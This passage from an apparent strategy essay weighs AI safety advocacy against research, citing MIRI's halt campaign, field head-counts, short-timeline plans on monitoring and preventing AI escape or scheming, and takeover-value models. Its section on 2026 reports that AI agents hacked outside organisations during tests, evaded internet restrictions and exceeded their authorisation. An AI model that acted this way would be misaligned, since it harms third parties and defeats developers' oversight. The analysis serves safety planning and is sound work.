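They argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would be unacceptable, so a reader can support a halt without sharing MIRI's near-certainty of doom. But a 10% chance only justifies great expense to reduce the danger. Someone who puts the risk at 10% and thinks alignment research is going well could reasonably spend the money on research instead.

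Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their agreement doesn't exist, and much of MIRI's work is meant to create it. In 2025 Soares and Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which reached number seven on the New York Times nonfiction list. For 2026, MIRI (2025) planned to support others who were raising the alarm, respond faster to news, and turn its governance papers into proposals that politicians could use directly. By March its communications team had grown from 5 people to 13 (MIRI, 2026), and Yudkowsky and Soares had joined other researchers in briefing Senator Bernie Sanders.

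Even MIRI planned to spend a substantial part of its budget on research as well as advocacy. Its median budget projection for 2026 was about $8 million, with $3.2 million for outreach, $2.3 million for research and $2.6 million for operations. Excluding operations, about 42% of the budget was for research, much of it to work out what an enforceable halt would look like. Most of the research money was for governance, although MIRI still pays for a small amount of technical alignment work.

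Politicians have paid more attention since MIRI changed course. Members of Congress have told MIRI that the book had a valuable effect on their thinking. Miotti reports in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that Alex Sobel, a British MP, introduced a bill in September to prohibit superintelligence, and that Sanders and Representative Casar announced similar legislation in the United States. Miotti runs ControlAI, which campaigns for such a ban, so he has an interest in showing that support for it is growing. Still, the bills are more than MIRI could point to in 2023, when its evidence was mostly a popular article and some attentive senators. But an introduced bill doesn't restrict anybody, and Sanders told viewers of a forum he hosted in April, described in MIRI's June newsletter, that the Senate had held "no serious discussion about this existential threat".

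### Three researchers for every advocate

Green-Lowe was executive director of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that most of the field's institutional donors had declined to fund. In 2025 he tried to count everyone working on AI governance in the United States, using organisations' websites and LinkedIn profiles. He classed people with titles such as "researcher", "fellow" or "policy analyst" as researchers, and people in government relations, communications or engagement as advocates. He split managers' time between the two categories according to what their staff did, and did the same for support staff.

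He arrived at the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or 3.6 researchers for every advocate. He is confident that his method, applied correctly, gives a ratio between 3 and 4. He didn't publish the list of names, because some organisations prefer to keep a low profile, but he said he would consider showing it to people with a good reason to see it.

The count covers only policy research and policy advocacy. Green-Lowe left out technical alignment researchers, government employees, most professors and students, and people whose organisations focus on recruitment, fundraising or conferences. He also left out the 22 staff of Epoch AI, which mainly studies trends in AI capabilities, and the ten people at his own organisation, who he expected would soon have to look for other jobs. He excluded researchers in Britain too, although he thinks much of their work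 applies to American policy.

He argues that the ratio matters because advocacy is the central activity and research supports it. In his view, the basic problem is that AI companies profit from taking risks with other people's lives, and more knowledge won't change that unless somebody persuades governments to act. He compares researchers to surveyors on a building site. One surveyor can make a thousand builders more productive, but if there are only two people on the site, both should be building.

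He also ranks work by how far it is from changing the companies' incentives. Government action changes those incentives directly, and advocates are one step away because they try to persuade governments. People who draft bills for the advocates are two steps away, people who comment on policy ideas are three, and people who write general papers about AI risk are four. He thinks drafting should occupy perhaps 10% or 20% of the governance field, and that most existing research is too far from any decision to have much effect.

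A small model shows what his argument requires. Suppose the good done by A advocates and R policy researchers is:

A × R^k

Here 1% more research makes each advocate about k% more effective. For a fixed number of people, the best ratio of researchers to advocates is then k. A ratio of 3.6 would be right only if 1% more research made each advocate about 3.6% more effective, which is hard to believe of a field that already has hundreds of papers. If research has diminishing returns, k is below one and advocates should outnumber researchers, as Green-Lowe says.

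The model assumes that policy research does good only by helping advocates. Green-Lowe accepts this assumption, but officials and company staff sometimes read research themselves. The assumption is wrong for technical research, because an engineer can adopt a better way of monitoring an AI system without a lobbyist's help. So the central-activity argument supports moving people from policy research to advocacy, but it gives an alignment researcher much less reason to change jobs.

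### Dickens's review

Michael Dickens compares advocacy with both kinds of research in a 2025 review for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that had asked him to look for neglected projects. He argues mainly that technical research already has other funders. AI companies pay for safety research, and several large grantmakers actively look for neglected technical projects. The companies also spend money on policy, but he thinks mostly to oppose safety regulation.

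On policy research, he cites Green-Lowe's ratio. He writes that people would ideally spend 10 to 20 years developing the field and agreeing on how to govern AI before advocating for policies, but that by then it would probably be too late. He thinks researchers already have some idea of how to write useful rules, and that further work has diminishing returns. His recommended projects include talking to policymakers about extinction risk and writing legislation.

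According to the review's executive summary, which Rethink Priorities prepared, "quick estimates" put funding for implementation (turning safety ideas into legal clauses, enforcement and public messages) at less than 10% of the funding for all research. The figure deserves little weight on its own, because Dickens writes in the main text that he made no serious attempt to estimate how much work goes into research and how much into policy or advocacy. He also didn't examine technical research, partly, he says, because he lacks the expertise, so his review doesn't compare the best advocacy projects with the best technical ones.

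### How much the counts depend on categories

A rough check gives some support to the 10% figure. *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety* includes a 2025 estimate of 600 full-time technical AI safety workers worldwide. If we add Green-Lowe's 202.5 policy researchers, the number of advocates he counts is about 7% of the number of researchers. The comparison mixes a worldwide count with an American one, so it leaves out advocates outside the US, and it measures people instead of money.

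*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) also estimates that the field has 500 full-time non-technical workers in 49 organisations. These include policy researchers as well as advocates, and some people who work on quite different subjects, so a donor who simply compared the 500 with the 600 technical workers could miss how neglected advocacy is. An employee of one listed institute, counted at 25 workers, thought that perhaps a quarter of its work concerned the governance of transformative AI, according to their comment on the analysis.

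Green-Lowe's ratio also changes with the people included, though less than one might expect.

| Version of the count | Researchers | Advocates | Researchers per advocate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As published | 202.5 | 55.75 | 3.6 |
| With his own ten staff as advocates | 202.5 | 65.75 | 3.1 |
| With 64 researchers at three British organisations | 266.5 | 55.75 | 4.8 |
| With his allowance for researchers who do some advocacy | about 180 | about 65 | 2.8 |

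Researchers who do some advocacy are the hardest to classify. Green-Lowe assumed that they spend 10% of their time on it and are half as effective per hour as professional advocates. The share of their time seems much higher at MIRI, where the chief executive, the president and the researchers on the governance team have done most of the organization's work with policymakers. A count by job title would classify that team as research.

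Drafting bills causes a similar problem. This report treats it as advocacy, while Green-Lowe puts it a step behind advocacy and counts policy analysts as researchers. If 50 of his researchers mainly drafted bills, counting them as advocates would cut the ratio to 1.4 to one. Moving about 73 would make the two groups equal. Since he found most of the research abstract, he would presumably say that far fewer were drafters. Advocates for strong AI rules do seem to have been a minority in 2025, but "three to one" is more precise than the evidence allows.

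MIRI has also gained money and staff since then. In December 2025 it was trying to raise $6 million. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), it raised $3.4 million, then received $2.9 million from an anonymous donor and $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The total is about twice its projected budget for 2026. If the eight people who joined its communications team count as advocates, MIRI alone has increased Green-Lowe's count of advocates by 14% and lowered his ratio to about 3.2, assuming nothing else changed. This isn't enough to overturn his conclusion, but a donor deciding whether to fund MIRI today shouldn't rely on its funding needs in 2025.

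### Neglect and tractability

A field can be neglected because it is hard to make progress in. Elsewhere in his review, Dickens suggests that the good done by an extra dollar may be inversely proportional to the money already invested. If research gets ten times as much money as advocacy, an extra dollar for advocacy would do ten times as much good as one for research, provided that doubling either budget would be equally useful. But if doubling the research budget would do twenty times as much good as doubling the advocacy budget, the extra dollar should go to research, even though research already has more money.

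So the argument from neglect still depends on how much politics can achieve. Dickens is somewhat more hopeful about policy than about alignment. He thinks we know enough about alignment to say that we are nowhere close to solving it, while it is less clear what it would take to pass good regulations. He notes that regulation is popular with the public, though not with Congress or the Trump administration, and that California's legislature passed an AI safety bill, SB 1047, which failed only because the governor vetoed it. That is a reason to think state laws are possible, but it is much weaker evidence about the prospects for a global halt, which Dickens considers the best outcome.

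Green-Lowe's evidence comes from his own meetings. Several congressional offices were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws don't cover AI developers, and one official asked for material explaining what a data centre is. Advocates can clearly inform officials, but it is unclear whether this changes any votes. Green-Lowe himself thinks a bill's chances depend more on the news and the strength of its supporters than on its exact quality. If so, extra advocates may achieve little in a quiet year but a great deal after a major AI incident, provided they already know the right officials.

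Green-Lowe suspects that donors are reluctant to fund advocacy because of bias rather than because advocacy doesn't work well. He looked up the staff of five major AI safety grantmakers and counted the equivalent of 19 people with research backgrounds and 5 with political experience, a ratio close to the one he found in the field. He concluded that researchers were funding the kind of work they understood. But the same numbers would appear if the grantmakers had good reasons to favour research and hired accordingly. Green-Lowe also has a stake in the question, because his own group was among the applicants the grantmakers turned down.

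### Whether advocates have enough to work with

Advocates also need policies to ask for, and Green-Lowe thinks they have plenty. He lists eleven that researchers proposed, often years earlier, but that nobody had drafted in detail or taken to politicians. The rules he favours are fairly modest, such as requiring companies to consult an auditor, an insurer or a regulator before releasing their most expensive models. He estimates that a strict version would cost the government about $60 million a year and the industry about $1 billion. More research would probably improve such rules only slightly.

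Plans for a global halt are much less ready. Scher and colleagues note that nobody knows how much computing power it takes to train a dangerous model, so their limits are cautious guesses. They also want chips that can reliably report how they are being used, and until engineers develop these, inspectors would need continuing physical access. In late 2025, MIRI said its governance team was only beginning to move from broad questions to detailed measures. Dickens wanted bills that would be enough by themselves to prevent extinction, and the closest thing he had found was a paper by two MIRI researchers listing questions that still needed answers.

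How much research an advocate needs therefore depends on the policy. Somebody campaigning for audits can mostly use existing research, but a campaign for MIRI's agreement may benefit as much from another engineer working on chip verification as from another lobbyist.

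## The case for research first

When MIRI (2024) explained its turn towards policy, it included a long dissent in a footnote from someone inside the organisation, identified as Lisa. This was almost certainly Lisa Thiergart, the only Lisa thanked in the post. She agreed that public communication and policy work could help in the short term. But over the next one to three years, she expected more from influencing decision-makers at AI companies and building a scientific consensus about the risks than from hoping for substantial regulation.

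Thiergart wanted MIRI to hire more empirical researchers. She thought technical arguments, ideally backed by experiments, could persuade government scientists, regulators and company leaders, and that the field needed these arguments more than philosophical ones aimed at the public. She still saw a role for governments, and her priority for the next year or two was policy research on how regulators could base safety standards on measurements of AI systems.

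Her three years run out in January 2027. No government has adopted the halt MIRI wanted, but California and New York have passed AI safety laws. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, safety frameworks like the one Anthropic wrote for itself served as a foundation for both laws and for the EU's AI Act. If those laws count as substantial, legislators moved faster than Thiergart seems to have expected. But the laws built on what companies were already doing, so influence over companies is more valuable.

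Researchers who expect AI within two or three years can take her argument further. On that schedule, most new laws will take effect only after a handful of companies have decided which systems to train, how closely to watch them and when to stop. The best work is then research those companies can adopt within months.

The earlier donor example shows how much this depends on adoption. On her shorter timelines, a practice that every developer adopts is worth 1.8 times as much as an equally effective law that is certain to pass. The practice is worth nothing if developers ignore it, but if the law has only a 10% chance of passing, a 6% chance that developers adopt the practice is enough to make it worth more than the law.

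### A plan for two or three years

Marius Hobbhahn works at Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems. In *What's the short timeline plan?*, Hobbhahn (2025) imagined an AI company telling him that it fully expected to build AGI by 2027 and would carry out any plan he gave it that caused a delay of no more than three months. His median estimate for when AI could replace a top researcher at an AI company was 2027, and he thought people with longer timelines should still give that schedule a chance of more than 10%.

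He assumed that the companies would keep racing and that nobody would make a major breakthrough in alignment. He also assumed no major treaties and no large new laws in the United States or Britain. At most, governments would require outside audits and make some of the companies' voluntary commitments compulsory.

Under those conditions he set two minimum goals. The company must prevent its most capable model from being stolen or copying itself elsewhere. It must also ensure that the first AI that greatly speeds up research is not scheming successfully, that is, working against its developers in ways they fail to detect or stop. If it meets both goals, the company can use that AI for safety research on more powerful systems.

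Hobbhahn's highest priorities were mostly improvements to existing methods, such as monitoring what models do, limiting the damage an untrustworthy model could cause, testing, and computer security. He wanted fundamental research to continue but gave it lower priority, because he thought working out the fundamentals first was too risky on such a short schedule. His argument therefore supports only some research. A five-year research project has the same timing problem as a five-year campaign for a law, and his plan supports theoretical work little more than it supports lobbying.

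A commenter on MIRI's update made nearly the opposite case for research. The commenter guessed that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried original approaches to alignment, many of them with similar assumptions, so their failure is weak evidence that the problem is unsolvable. Physicists spent decades looking for the ether before Einstein showed that they had the wrong concepts, and progress then came quickly. The commenter therefore wanted more people to develop their own approaches, and thought a solution was possible within ten years or much sooner. Someone who expects AI in two years could accept this and still follow Hobbhahn, since the breakthrough would probably come too late.

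Hobbhahn admits that his plan is inconsistent in places. He wants companies to keep their models' written reasoning understandable to people, even if this doubles the cost of ordinary uses and makes high-stakes uses cost five times as much. He points out that a company that refuses to wait more than three months might also refuse to pay that much.

At least one company has organised research around short timelines. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes auditing a model repeatedly while building it. If the audits find signs of misalignment, developers look for the cause, undo part of the training and try again. Anthropic says this idea has already motivated major parts of its safety research. If the attempts keep failing in the same way, Anthropic would change plans and try to explain why alignment doesn't seem tractable. Whether a company would stop at that point is much harder to predict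 than whether it would run the audits.

### Ten people in a careless company

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that develops safeguards for AI systems that might be untrustworthy, assumes less cooperation than Hobbhahn does. He thinks a careful company would want less than a 1% chance of its AIs escaping during their first year of use, but that competition will probably stop companies from holding themselves to that standard. In *Ten people on the inside* (Shlegeris, 2025), he therefore plans for a company in which ten employees are seriously worried about misalignment and the leadership mostly isn't.

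These ten people might get 3% of the company's computing power. They could freely introduce safeguards that didn't require colleagues to change how they worked, but the company would reverse any that did. Shlegeris considers it pretty likely that, on short timelines, at least some leading companies will have no more political will than this. He developed many of these ideas with Ryan Greenblatt, who later included a scenario with a similar small team as one of the two he most wanted people to prepare for.

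Shlegeris concludes that researchers should work now on safeguards that need little money or cooperation. He expects far more people worried about AI risk to be outside a careless AI company than inside it, so outsiders should develop methods that the ten worried people inside can use. If the careless company is also the leader, its more responsible rivals should perhaps prioritize research that the leader could adopt over reducing the risks from their own systems.

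Commenters who know large companies doubted that the ten could do so much. One, drawing on experience at Google, wrote that "approximately zero" useful measures can be adopted without changing other people's work. The same commenter thought ten people among a thousand researchers would get perhaps 0.3% of the computing power, a tenth of Shlegeris's figure, but could still do useful safety work with it. Another suggested that the company might keep its teams apart, avoid hiring people who worry about misalignment, or give its most important project to a small trusted group.

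The disagreement about computing power therefore matters less than the one about cooperation. If nearly every useful safeguard inconveniences somebody, even research that uses little computing power needs managers' support, and Shlegeris's plan assumes that the ten have very little of it.

### What companies did in 2026

Two decisions at OpenAI are good evidence that companies act on safety findings. In August, Reuters reported that OpenAI could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra would reach the "critical" level of cybersecurity capability (*OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*). The company paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its strengthened controls. In September, Reuters covered a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests in which the model did not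 reliably stay within what it was authorised to do (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*).

Other pauses followed incidents. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. OpenAI then paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

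Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, it reported halting external cyber evaluations and pausing some higher-risk training for several weeks.

The broadest pause came in September, when OpenAI said it would stop all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India attributed the pause to an agent that had evaded internet restrictions during training and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training only once it was confident it had additional safeguards.

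So companies will sometimes accept delays for safety, including delays to their most valuable products. The shelved release is the strongest example, because OpenAI acted on a test result before the public had the model. But customers would also have complained about a model that exceeded its instructions. OpenAI might be slower to act on a finding that worried only its safety team, such as faint evidence that a well-behaved model was hiding its goals.

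The pauses that followed incidents are weaker evidence for funding research. OpenAI didn't need a new scientific result to see that something had gone wrong at Hugging Face, although it did need people who could investigate and fix it. Those pauses also tended to be short. The two-week pause is well within the three months that Hobbhahn's imaginary company would tolerate, and Anthropic's pause of several weeks probably is too.

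Stopping work is also different from adopting a new method. The test of GPT-6.1 Astra was internal, so it is mainly evidence for doing safety research inside the leading companies. For researchers elsewhere, a more relevant case would be a company adopting a safeguard that outsiders developed, even though it slowed the company's engineers.

### The pause pledge Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, set out the precautions required at each level of AI capability. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy's statement that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" when precautions can't keep up with capabilities.

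On 24 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) released version 3.0 without that commitment. Shapero (2026), in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*, quotes the company's reasoning that if one developer paused while others continued without strong precautions, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world might be less safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

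The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect that day has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. According to Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses*, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. By 8 July, Anthropic had revised the policy four more times. Companies may have good reasons to revise such policies often, but outsiders can't rely on commitments that a company can change every few weeks.

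This is the best evidence against the research-first argument, because Anthropic takes catastrophic risk more seriously than most companies and still gave competition as a reason for dropping the pledge. Yet Anthropic paused some of its training that same summer, so the lack of a pledge did not mean it would never pause. But that partial pause was much easier than what the old pledge covered, which was to stop building more powerful models and let rivals pull ahead.

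### When competition is strongest

Advocates reply that voluntary safeguards fail when they matter most, because a company is most tempted to skip a burdensome precaution when a rival is close behind and the next model could decide the race. Semafor reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no single company can slow down without regulation. If they're right, a better safeguard won't be enough unless somebody also makes every competitor use it.

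How much this matters depends on how dangerous each company is. Suppose three companies build superintelligence at about the same time, their risks are independent, and a failure at any one of them would be catastrophic. A new safeguard halves the risk at each company that uses it.

| Risk at each company | Overall risk with no safeguard | If one company uses it | If all three use it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
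| 20% | 48.8% | 42.4% | 27.1% |
| 50% | 87.5% | 81.3% | 57.8% |
| 80% | 99.2% | 97.6% | 78.4% |

When the risk at each company is 20%, convincing one of them achieves about 30% as much as a rule that binds all three. At 80%, it achieves only about 8% as much, because the other two will probably cause a catastrophe anyway. A high p(doom) therefore favours binding rules over voluntary adoption by one company, although at 80% risk a law with less than an 8% chance of passing in time would still achieve less on average than convincing one company. If one company is far ahead of the others, it accounts for most of the risk, and convincing it is worth nearly as much as a general rule.

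Advocates also question the assumption that governments will do nothing. In a comment on *What's the short timeline plan?*, Akash pointed out that Hobbhahn's plan leaves out most work that could get the US government involved or help it act sensibly once it was. Governments sometimes change course quickly, as the United States did when it passed the Patriot Act after the September 11 attacks. A short-timeline plan built around government would include briefing senior officials, preparing for emergencies, and having proposals ready in case politicians wanted them.

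*Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a forum post from about October 2025, applies the argument from neglect to people who place more hope in safety work during an AI race than in stopping the race. Its author claims that far more money already goes to such safety work than to international coordination, but gives no figures.

Shlegeris can answer that he never expected companies to behave well under competition. His safeguards are meant to require so little that a careless company would find it easier to allow them than to fire the people who want them. If he is right about how little they require, every company could use them without losing ground to its rivals, so the race would be less of an obstacle. This answer doesn't cover burdensome precautions or long pauses, and people who think only those would be enough have good reason to prefer advocacy.

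Some research could also make governments and companies more willing to act. The first job Shlegeris gives the ten employees is to build concrete evidence of risk. Hobbhahn wants demonstrations that policymakers can understand, because these can turn a distant, theoretical problem into an urgent one. Akash's list also starts with demonstrations of dangerous capabilities, so an engineer who can build a convincing one would be useful to both sides. A commenter under Shlegeris's post warned that a careless company might stop its staff from publishing such evidence, but might also distrust evidence from outsiders.

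## The case for preparing for longer timelines

Hobbhahn wrote his plan for a world in which AI arrives within two or three years, but people with short median timelines don't have to plan for an early date. Someone whose median estimate is 2030 may do best to prepare for later dates if her work would do much more good then, even if 2027 worries her most.

To decide, she needs to estimate leverage, which is how much good an effort would do if a particular timeline turned out to be correct. The value of work aimed at one period is roughly the probability that AI arrives then, multiplied by the work's leverage in that case. Oscar Delaney notes in *What timelines to act on* that people have paid far more attention to the probabilities than to the leverage.

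### Where doom and survival are concentrated

Two of the reasons Delaney lists for acting on shorter or longer timelines depend on p(doom), and they point in opposite directions. The first is what he calls "firefighting". If p(doom) is low, much of the danger probably comes from AI arriving unusually soon, so anyone trying to prevent a catastrophe should concentrate on scenarios where it does. The second is "playing to your outs", the card player's strategy that Ladish recommended. If p(doom) is very high, humanity probably survives mainly in futures where AI takes a long time to arrive, so investing in those futures may do more good.

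Suppose AI is equally likely to arrive early or late. An optimist puts the risk of doom at 20% if it arrives early and 2% if it arrives late. Her overall p(doom) is 11%, and early arrival accounts for 10 of those 11 percentage points (91%), which favours immediate work. A pessimist puts the risk at 99% if AI arrives early and 80% if it arrives late. Her overall chance of survival is 10.5%, and late arrival accounts for 10 of those 10.5 points (95%), which favours work that is slow to produce results.

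But neither percentage measures leverage. If early and late AI are equally likely and early AI is more dangerous, most of the doom comes with early AI and most of the survival with late AI. The optimist could have cited the 55% of survival that comes with late AI, and the pessimist the 55% of doom that comes with early AI. Each would then have reached the opposite of their original conclusion without changing their beliefs.

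The formula for small shifts in log-odds, p × (1 − p) × d, is a better guide. The table's last column compares how much the same small shift would reduce the risk if AI arrives early and if it arrives late.

| | Risk if early | Risk if late | Share of doom that is early | Share of survival that is late | Where the same shift does more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Optimist | 20% | 2% | 91% | 55% | Early, by 8 times |
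| Someone in between | 50% | 20% | 71% | 62% | Early, by 1.6 times |
| Pessimist | 99% | 80% | 55% | 95% | Late, by 16 times |

The same shift always has a larger effect where the risk is closer to 50%. The optimist's risk estimate is closer to 50% if AI arrives early, and the pessimist's is closer if it arrives late, so Delaney's advice to each of them is sound.

This argument holds only if work shifts the log-odds about equally whether AI arrives early or late, and often it won't. A programme that recruits students does almost nothing if AI arrives next year. An urgent safety project may be equally useless if a company is already training the dangerous system in secret. The optimist should still choose the slow investment if it would shift the log-odds more than eight times as much with late AI as urgent work would with early AI. Her gain would be small, however, because removing all the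 risk from late AI would lower her p(doom) by only one percentage point.

Delaney's other reasons are mostly about how much people can achieve. If AI comes soon, fewer people will have had the chance to work on safety, so each of them counts for more. We can also better predict how companies will build AI that arrives soon. And people who prepare for AI to come early can usually change plans if it doesn't, but they may have no time to switch if they prepared for it to come late.

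Many people in the field are young and will have more influence in ten years. Some projects have many steps that must happen one after another. Politics may also become more favourable, particularly if the Trump administration is unusually unlikely to listen to advocates of AI safety rules.

Delaney thinks the reasons for focusing on shorter timelines are a bit stronger, and suggests planning around the 30th percentile of one's timelines. For the donor in the earlier example, who originally gave AI a 25% chance of arriving within two years and 50% within five, that would mean planning for AI to arrive about 2.6 years from now. He calls this rule very simplistic, because in theory she should consider the effects of her work on every timeline, weighted by probability.

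### The value of the future after AI

So far, we have treated every future in which humanity survives as equally good. Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill drop that assumption in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note from January. They compare three scenarios, in which AI takes over all AI research and development by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. This is a narrower milestone than transformative AI. (Levin argues in Multiplier's *Timelines to what?* that timelines should instead refer to when people will make the most important decisions.)

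In the 2027 scenario, a leading American company very likely builds transformative AI in a world much like today's, with no binding international agreement. Progress after that is fast. In the 2035 scenario, governments and businesses have had years to get used to AI, and China has a substantial chance of being in the lead. In the 2045 scenario, China and the United States are about equally likely to lead, and progress after transformative AI is probably slower.

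Taylor and MacAskill distinguish work that prevents an AI takeover from work that improves the future if there is no takeover, for example by preventing a small group from using AI to seize power. They value the two like this:

- Preventing takeover: the reduction in takeover risk × the value of the future without a takeover
- Improving the future: the increase in that value × the chance of avoiding a takeover

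To estimate the value of the future without a takeover, they use a scale on which a takeover is worth 0 and the best achievable future is worth 1. They assume that nearly all the expected value comes from getting close to the best future, which requires several things to go right. They each guessed the probabilities of these things separately and multiplied them.

| Probability, if there is no takeover | Taylor: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 |
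| --- | --- | --- |
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% / 80% / 75% | 80.1% / 86.5% / 80.1% |
| No other global catastrophe | 97% / 96% / 95% | 98.5% / 97% / 95.5% |
| People with good enough values have power | 57% / 65% / 55% | 16% / 19.5% / 13.7% |
| They reflect well and can bargain with people who hold other values | 50% / 55% / 40% | 34.5% / 41.6% / 40.1% |
| Value of the future | 0.21 / 0.27 / 0.14 | 0.044 / 0.068 / 0.043 |

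Taylor's probabilities for 2045 actually multiply to about 0.16, but 2045 still comes last in her ranking.

Her estimates of the risk of extreme power concentration, in which fewer than 20 people control almost all the world's resources, show why the middle date does best. In 2027, she gives the United States an 85% chance of gaining a decisive advantage, and a 22% chance of a coup if it does. She gives China a 10% chance of gaining that advantage, and a 50% chance of extreme concentration if it does. Together, these put the risk of extreme concentration at about 24%. By 2035, the coup risk in a dominant United States falls to 10%, but China's chance of dominance rises to 30%, and the total risk is about 20%. By 2045, China's chance of dominance is 50%, and the total risk rises again.

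On Taylor's figures, the future is worth 1.29 times as much in the 2035 scenario as in the 2027 one (0.27 divided by 0.21), and on MacAskill's, 1.54 times as much. Preventing a takeover is therefore worth more in the 2035 scenario. If some work would lower takeover risk by one percentage point in that scenario, work aimed at 2027 has higher leverage only if it would lower the risk by more than 1.29 percentage points on Taylor's figures, or 1.54 on MacAskill's.

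These break-even points don't account for how likely each scenario is. Someone who thinks the 2027 scenario is twice as likely as the 2035 one can halve them, to about 0.65 and 0.77 points. Since the note was published, Lifland's median for a Superhuman AI Researcher, a similar milestone, has moved to 2027. For anyone who trusts his forecast, the difference in probability probably outweighs the difference in value. For someone who trusts the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, probability and value both favour the later date.

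Taylor and MacAskill warn readers not to rely on the ranking. They first expected the longest timelines to produce the best futures, but changed their minds partly because of China's growing chance of leading. They write that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on a different day, could easily have put the short timelines first.

Most of the advantage of 2035 also comes from the two rows that are hardest to estimate, which cover people's values and how well they reflect and bargain. If we keep only the rows on concentrated power and other catastrophes, the future in 2035 is worth 4% more than in 2027 on Taylor's figures and 6% more on MacAskill's. A reader who mainly wants to avoid extinction and dictatorship therefore has almost no reason to favour 2035 on these grounds.

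Timelines may also affect how much takeover risk people can remove. The effective altruism community, which funds and staffs much AI safety work, has grown by 10–25% a year. If that continued, it would have two to six times as many resources after eight more years. But governments and other donors would also have had longer to notice the danger, so there might be less left for the community to do. Taylor and MacAskill conclude that work against takeover probably has the highest leverage if AI arrives in two to ten years, nearer two for people who can start work now and nearer ten for donors.

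For work that improves the future, they tentatively favour preparing for timelines longer than ten years, because humanity is more likely to avoid an AI takeover in those scenarios. If the chance of avoiding one were 60% in the 2027 scenario and 80% in the 2045 scenario, the same improvement would be worth a third more in the second.

However, later AI might not be safer. Today's models learn from human writing, which may make it relatively easy to train them to act on human values, and later systems might work quite differently. Taylor and MacAskill think this is the most convincing reason to expect less risk from early AI, though they still expect later AI to be safer overall. Anyone who thinks early AI would be safer overall would also have to reverse the risks in Delaney's two examples.

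### Planning for a wide range of dates

Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, argues in *Broad Timelines* (2026) that people should spread their probability over a wide range of dates instead of choosing between short and long timelines. Well-informed experts keep disagreeing, he reasons, so anyone who settles on a narrow range has to assume that equally well-informed people have almost no chance of being right.

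Ord also points out that supposed opponents often have wide distributions themselves. In March, Kokotajlo's most likely year for AI that matched top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would exist by then. His median was 2030, and he gave a 10% chance that it would arrive after 2050. Ord divided this distribution into presidential terms and found a 28% chance that such AI would arrive during the current term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that, and 24% later. An advocate who planned only for the most likely term would be ignoring 65% of the probability. The AI Futures Project's forecasts have become shorter since then, but planning for more than one term is still useful to anyone who sees a substantial chance of late dates.

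Ord's median date is 2038 for AI that could take over the world if misaligned and is doubling the pace of scientific and technological progress. His 80% range is from three to 100 years away.

Ord uses these estimates to judge slow projects. A book takes about five years to be written, published and read widely enough to have much influence. He gives transformative AI a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years, so by the lag calculation used earlier, a new book would keep 80% of the value it would have if AI were certain to come later. For the donor with shorter timelines, who gives AI a 75% chance of arriving within five years, the book would keep only 25% of its value.

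In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), Ord argues that a five-year project might lose 20% or 50% of its expected value because AI could arrive first, but would still be the better choice if it could otherwise do 10 or 100 times as much good as a quick one. On the donor's shorter timelines, it would need to do only about four times as much good as a project with immediate results to be the better choice. Ord thinks people reject slow projects partly because they imagine how foolish they would feel if AI made years of work obsolete, but a project can fail in that way and still have been the best choice at the time.

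It is hard to know which projects really are ten times better. Ord's examples include Giving What We Can, which he and MacAskill launched in 2009 to encourage people to donate to effective charities. More than 10,000 people have joined. He also mentions the field of AI governance, which Allan Dafoe was trying to found ten years ago and which now has hundreds of practitioners. Both succeeded, but we don't hear about most of the organisations and fields that came to nothing. Someone considering a new project should compare its average result, including the likely failures, with the quick alternative.

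Ord thinks people should prepare for AI arriving early as well as later. He compares the situation to that of a town near a volcano that some experts expect to erupt within a year and others in ten years or more. The town needs an evacuation plan in case the volcano erupts soon, but it should also start building earthworks to divert the lava. He thinks governments do much too little to prepare for early AI, while the people most worried about AI may already be giving that possibility too much weight.

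### Whether urgent work is still useful later

Greenblatt agreed with many points in Ord's essay but replied that most people should still focus on short timelines. He thought there was perhaps a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research and development within two and a half years, and a 50% chance within five.

He also thinks work aimed at short timelines has more leverage. In his view, people neglect them, and they are easier to plan for because less will have changed. He also considers them riskier, and thinks most work achieves more where the risk is higher. He admits that this last claim depends on his views about the level of risk. The earlier table shows why, because the pessimist puts the risk from early AI so high that the same shift in log-odds reduces it very little.

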